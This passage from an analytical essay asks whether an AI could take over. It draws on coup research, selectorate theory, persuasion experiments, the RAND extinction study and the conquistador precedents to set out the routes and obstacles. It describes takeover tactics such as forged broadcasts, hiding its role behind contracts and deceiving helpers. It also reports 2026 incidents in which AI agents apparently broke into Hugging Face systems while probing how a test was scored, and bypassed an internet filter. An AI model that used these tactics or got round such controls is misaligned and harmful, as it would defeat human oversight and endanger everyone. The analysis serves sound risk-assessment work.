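How much these savings matter depends on how a project's time is split between thinking and physical tests. Suppose a project takes people four years, three for thinking and one for tests. An AI that thought a hundred times faster would finish the thinking in 11 days but would still need a year for the tests, so the project would go less than four times as fast. If better designs made half the tests unnecessary and the AI ran the rest in two parallel groups, testing would take three months and the project would go about fourteen times as fast.

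Running tests side by side does not help when each test depends on the result of the one before, or when the thing being tested is slow. Engineers can run a bearing harder than normal to learn sooner whether it will wear out after five years, but the test still takes time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between Lee and his critics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists the speed of the outside world among the limits on what intelligence can achieve, because cells and animals take time to grow. He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, partly by designing better experiments and finding ways round the obstacles.

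A tenfold speedup would be extraordinary, but a chip supply chain that took people twenty years to build would still take an AI two, and the AI would need power and repairs throughout. A company that spent those years improving chips for ordinary customers could easily get both. Slow experiments are therefore a much greater obstacle to an AI in open conflict than to one still working for a company.

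### The RAND study of extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

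They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and widely spread. They could not rule out extinction by disease, but isolated communities would be hard to reach. Gases far more potent than carbon dioxide at heating the atmosphere could in principle make the planet uninhabitable, although it was unclear how much an AI would add to that danger. None of these outcomes could happen by accident.

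The team concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The fourth is self-sufficiency. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND study's judgement that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

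The difficulty of killing everyone is little reassurance that nobody could take over, because extinction is in some ways harder to achieve than world power. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, perhaps enough to restore the species, so it would not meet the RAND test for extinction. It would still destroy every government and army that could resist an AI. An AI could also gain world power while a few million people in remote places remained outside its control.

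Seizing power is harder than causing extinction in another respect, because an AI that ruled people would have to keep them obedient for years. It would also want to keep ports, factories and power lines intact, which rules out the most destructive weapons. But it would not need the fourth ability on RAND's list if its subjects kept working.

### Conditions that people can observe

Most of the physical conditions for self-sufficiency would be visible to engineers, inspectors or insurers. In October 2026 they stand as follows.

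| Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company can buy the computing, electricity and repairs its AI needs | Met | Suppliers sell them to lawful customers |
| Servers run for a year or more with nobody touching them | Partly met | Microsoft's ran for two years, but on a small scale and with power from shore |
| A regional grid runs for a month without staff | Unmet | No grid operator is known to have done it |
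| Robots repair servers, power lines and other robots without help | Unmet | People do nearly all of this work |
| Robots build robots, including all the parts, without people | Partly met | Fanuc's plant runs for up to a month on parts from outside |
| AI systems can make advanced chips without human workers | Unmet | Every stage of the supply chain still employs skilled staff |
| A million robots can do most manual work | Unmet | Few humanoids can do much useful work |
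| Armed machines can fight without human crews | Partly met | Some drones can find targets alone, but people arm, launch and supply them |

Progress on one condition would not make up for the lack of another. A million capable robots would be of little use to an AI whose data centres had no electricity, and an automated grid would not replace worn-out chips. An AI that people were still willing to work for would not need most of these conditions.

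## Whose cooperation a takeover would need

Until it became self-sufficient, an AI that wanted to rule the world would have to rule through people. It would need soldiers and police to obey it, officials to pass on its orders, and technicians to keep its computers running. Human rulers depend on others in the same way. A dictator cannot arrest a crowd alone, and he may lose power within a day if the police refuse to act.

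Several thousand people already carry out the shipping AI's orders. Helping it seize a government would be a very different choice, and research on coups offers some of the best evidence on how people make that choice.

### How officers choose a side

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied military coups from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed many officers in Ghana who had joined or resisted them. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They backed the side they expected to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Singh therefore treats coups as *coordination games*, which he defines as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should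 read this first*).

Let *L* be what an officer loses by joining a coup that fails, *M* what he loses by opposing one that succeeds, and *G* what he gains by joining one that succeeds. If he opposes a coup that fails, he stays as he is. He does better to join whenever the chance of success is above

*L* ÷ (*L* + *M* + *G*)

If *L* is 10 and the other two are 5 each, the threshold is 50 per cent. If every officer puts the chance of success at 60 per cent, they all join and the coup succeeds. With the same officers, weapons and grievances, nobody joins and the coup fails if they all put the chance at 40 per cent.

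Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain. Singh found that they do best when they seize the main broadcasting station and announce that they have already won, without dwelling on their reasons. In August 1991, the Soviet officials who tried to oust Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who opposed them. But Yeltsin's supporters spread reports, many of them false, that troops were deserting the plotters. The plotters began to doubt that their men would obey and called off an attack on the parliament.

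Singh also found that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers because, he argues, generals are better able to convince others that the outcome is settled. Sutton (2016) points out in a review that generals may also command more troops. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that beliefs mattered more elsewhere. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers occupied much of central Tokyo with more than a thousand soldiers, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, and their support collapsed.

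In Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, the plotters seized a television station and announced that they had taken over. President Erdoğan responded through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks. Singh thought the broadcast was unconvincing because a newscaster read an anonymous statement. He explained in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that people believe a general who shows his face, because he would be unlikely to take that risk unless he expected to win.

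An AI could forge a hundred such broadcasts and send every officer a different message. But it has no life to risk, and once officers know it can imitate any general, seeing a general on screen will no longer convince them either. In the confusion, many would probably wait for orders through their usual channels, which would help the existing government.

### How often coups succeed

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54 per cent. It also lists 281 conspiracies. If these count as failures, the rate falls to 41 per cent. *Coups and regimes*, a working paper based on different data, gives 245 successes in 491 attempts since 1950, or 50 per cent.

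The standard for success in such lists is modest. The political scientists Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They also include only attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite, who already have commands or offices and can drop a plan that looks hopeless. The shipping AI commands no troops, so a success rate of about one half is weak evidence about its own chances.

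A coup also gives control of only one country. If an AI needed coups to succeed in ten countries, and each had an independent 54 per cent chance, all ten would succeed about once in 500 attempts. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a first success might give the AI a powerful army or put the other nine governments on guard.

### Keeping supporters loyal

A ruler who wins a coup still depends on others. The political scientists Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson helped develop *selectorate theory*, which explains how leaders stay in office. The *selectorate* is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support keeps the leader in power. This coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

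*Policy Failure and Political Survival* explains that a leader with a large coalition has to provide good policies, because there are too many supporters to bribe. A leader with a small coalition can give each member money and privileges. If the selectorate (the pool of people from which a leader can draw supporters) is large, they also have reason to stay loyal, since a new leader could easily do without them. Suppose a new leader needs 50 supporters and picks them at random from 5,000 people. An insider who helps overthrow the old leader then has a one in a hundred chance of keeping his privileges.

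The theory also applies to companies. *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk on the theory, counts shareholders among those with a legal say in choosing leaders. The shipping AI's winning coalition is a majority of the board and the largest shareholders, and high profits are enough to satisfy them. To rule a country, the AI would need a second coalition of officers, police chiefs and officials, who would risk treason charges that dividends could not protect them from.

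### Promises that no court will enforce

A ship's engineer who works for the AI doesn't need to trust it much, because courts enforce the contract, and would lose at most a job by refusing an unlawful order. People who help an AI seize power risk prison or death, and most of their reward would come after the AI had won, when it might no longer need them.

Suppose an officer thinks there is a probability *k* that the AI will keep its word. The promised reward is then worth only *k* × *G* to him. Threats lose force in the same way, because a threat works only if the AI will spare those who comply. The chance of success he needs before joining becomes

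*L* ÷ (*L* + *k* × (*M* + *G*))

With the earlier numbers, the threshold is 50 per cent if he trusts the AI completely, 67 per cent if *k* is one half, and 91 per cent if *k* is one in ten. If he doesn't trust it at all, he will never join.

Human plotters have this problem too, but they often know one another from the same regiment or family, and they expect to go on needing one another. An AI would have to find substitutes for these ties. It could pay in advance, but an officer might take the money and report the plot. Its ten years of honest dealing with banks and ports would give people some reason to trust it, although courts could enforce those deals. Language models have so far been poor at keeping agreements without courts. In simulated markets, for example, they have broken truces.

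An AI has one possible advantage over a human plotter, because experts can inspect a program in a way they cannot inspect a person's mind. But developers cannot yet reliably tell what a model's aims are by inspecting it. The officer would also have to be sure that the inspected program was the one that would govern, and that the AI would not replace it afterwards.

The AI might instead give its supporters lasting control over something it needs, such as the electricity supply to its data centres. Its promise to them would then be easier to believe, because they could cut off the electricity if it broke its word. But this would work only until the AI had its own power stations and robots to run them, so its human allies would have less reason to trust it as it came closer to self-sufficiency.

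Deception would avoid much of this difficulty. A technician who thinks she is maintaining servers for a shipping line needs no promise beyond her wages, and an officer might accept money he believes comes from a faction of his own generals. The shipping AI's business skills would be most useful here, because it could get a lot of help through ordinary contracts. But it could not disguise an order to arrest the cabinet in the same way, and the people carrying out that order would have to decide whom to believe.

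### Replacing the people who might refuse

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, argues that AI could remove the need for most of this cooperation. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally could use AI systems that obeyed only the president to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help.

They also warn that someone who helps build AI systems could give the systems a secret loyalty that survives when an army or ministry adopts them. Another danger they describe is that a small group could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, design weapons or break into networks before anyone else could respond. Their remedies include building AI that refuses to help with a coup, having outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions.

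If obedient AIs replaced soldiers and officials, a ruler would need the support of only a handful of people, the group that selectorate theory calls the winning coalition. It would also change Singh's coordination game, in which officers hesitate because each has to guess what the others will do. A thousand copies of one obedient AI would not need to guess. Armies have not yet handed over enough work to AI for this to happen, but the danger would grow as governments automate.

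The argument is mainly about a human leader seizing power. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025) introduces Davidson's recent work as a study of humans using AI to stage a coup. A president who tries this already holds a lawful office, and soldiers may not realise at first that an order is illegal. An AI acting for itself would have no such office, so it would need a human figurehead or control of the military's AI systems, which the military might have bought from a different developer.

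A human plotter might also give an AI the chance to seize power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for an AI with its own aims to take that power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the seizure and could not easily have people watching it at the same time. The commenter added, more hopefully, that if the AI seized a country and then handed it to the person who gave the order, that would be some evidence that AI does what people tell it to do.

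The shipping AI's business record would help it very little on this second route. A general planning a coup would look for an AI that was good at military planning and obeyed him, and ten years of winning freight contracts would not make the shipping AI an obvious choice.

### Experiments on persuasion

If an AI could not replace people, it would have to win them over. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI's ability to persuade with that of skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

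In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

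| Persuader | Number | Average shift beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance. No human persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to people, depending on the group of persuaders.

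The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It sent messages of about 294 words in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to change people's views more. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

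In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. When the experimenters offered the donors a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, they found no lasting effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

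These results are strong evidence against the idea that trained people can match AI at persuasion by text. They are a much weaker test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. A person who gives 20 pence of an unexpected bonus to a children's charity gives up very little, for a cause few people oppose.

An officer whom an AI asked to help seize power would be risking his life. He could take days to decide, ask a colleague or his own AI adviser, and report the conversation. A long, fast stream of claims may also work less well on someone who has a strong reason to check them. If he agreed, he would have to remain willing until the day of the coup, which might be months later. The AI could talk to him every evening until then, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations keep the effects of persuasion from fading.

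AI persuasion looks more useful for lawful influence than for getting people to break the law. A few percentage points can decide an election or a shareholder vote, and voters don't risk prison. An AI with the money and permission to hold millions of conversations might gain a lot of influence this way before anyone had to break the law. However, the participants in these experiments were paid to keep talking, and most voters would not be.

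### Small forces and local allies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, thinks a takeover might not need overwhelming technology or irresistible persuasion. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he points to three European commanders who defeated much larger powers in the early 1500s.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, took the Aztec emperor hostage in his capital, and conquered the city two years later. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its ruler at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can win with somewhat better technology and diplomacy, even if it knows little about the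 place and fights among itself. In his version of an AI takeover, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge.

Matthew Barnett objected under the post that disease explains more than cunning. He cited the historians Charles Mann and Alfred Crosby and the geographer Jared Diamond, and noted that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and that people there had resistance to the same diseases. Kokotajlo added that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories, and said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

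The dates partly support each of them. Cortés took the emperor hostage before smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, so disease cannot explain that success. But the Aztecs then drove him out of the city with heavy losses, and he captured it only after an epidemic had killed many of its defenders, including the next emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous ruler and led to the civil war that was ending when Pizarro arrived. Disease played no part in Afonso's victories, as Kokotajlo points out, but Afonso held ports rather than empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

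Local allies were at least as important. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés began the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, so at most about one in eighty of his soldiers was Spanish. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), gives much of the credit to these allies and to disease. The people of Tlaxcala had long been at war with the Aztecs and needed little persuasion to keep fighting. Stories of brilliant Spanish diplomacy also rely heavily on the conquerors' own accounts. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and the local people as childlike.

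Kokotajlo is too generous to the conquistadors when he says they had few failures to set against their successes. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived to reach Mexico City. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

The conquests are good evidence that an outsider can gain power by joining a conflict that already divides its opponents. An AI that could offer one state, party or general a way to defeat another would not have to persuade an army to serve a machine. The conquests are weaker evidence that the outsider needs only a small advantage in skill, because epidemics and civil wars caused so much of the damage. Cortés's allies also did not know what Spain would do to them afterwards, while people have been reading about treacherous machines for a century.

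### How people responded to the incidents of 2026

Sceptics expect that failed takeover attempts would unite people against AI. No AI is known to have attempted a takeover, but in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents reportedly took part (*Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, AFP, 2026). METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

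OpenAI, the company responsible, reacted first. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. A Senate investigation followed in September. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) then called for a slower pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

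On 20 September another OpenAI agent bypassed an internet filter during training. The company paused training and other work with its most capable models in response, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Within days the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. President Trump and six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and he promised never to "stifle" AI.

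Customers do not seem deterred. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's yearly revenue at nearly $70 billion, compared with just over $40 billion reported in August.

The concern outlasted the few days of headlines that one commenter had predicted would follow a failed takeover, and it led two rival governments to talk to each other. But companies chose most of the restrictions for themselves, their leaders disagreed about how much to slow down, and a similar failure happened about ten weeks after the first. People might respond much more forcefully to an AI that had killed someone or tried to overthrow a government, but the events of 2026 give little reason to assume that lesser warnings would unite them.

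### What an AI would need people to believe

An AI could seize power even if most people hated it, but commanders, senior officials and key technicians in several powerful countries would have to expect one another to comply. They would also have to believe that the AI would treat them better if they complied. The AI could reduce the number of people it had to convince by replacing some of them, hiding its role behind ordinary contracts, or backing one side in an existing conflict. All of these would be easier if governments had already given AI control of their police and armies.

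A takeover would fail if enough of the people it depended on refused to cooperate at about the same time. An officer who expects his colleagues to resist is safer resisting with them, so not everyone would have to be brave or well informed. But they would need a way to learn each other's intentions that the AI could not forge or block, such as meeting in person. Without one, the AI might keep running even if every engineer at a data centre were willing to cut the power, because each might expect to be the only one.
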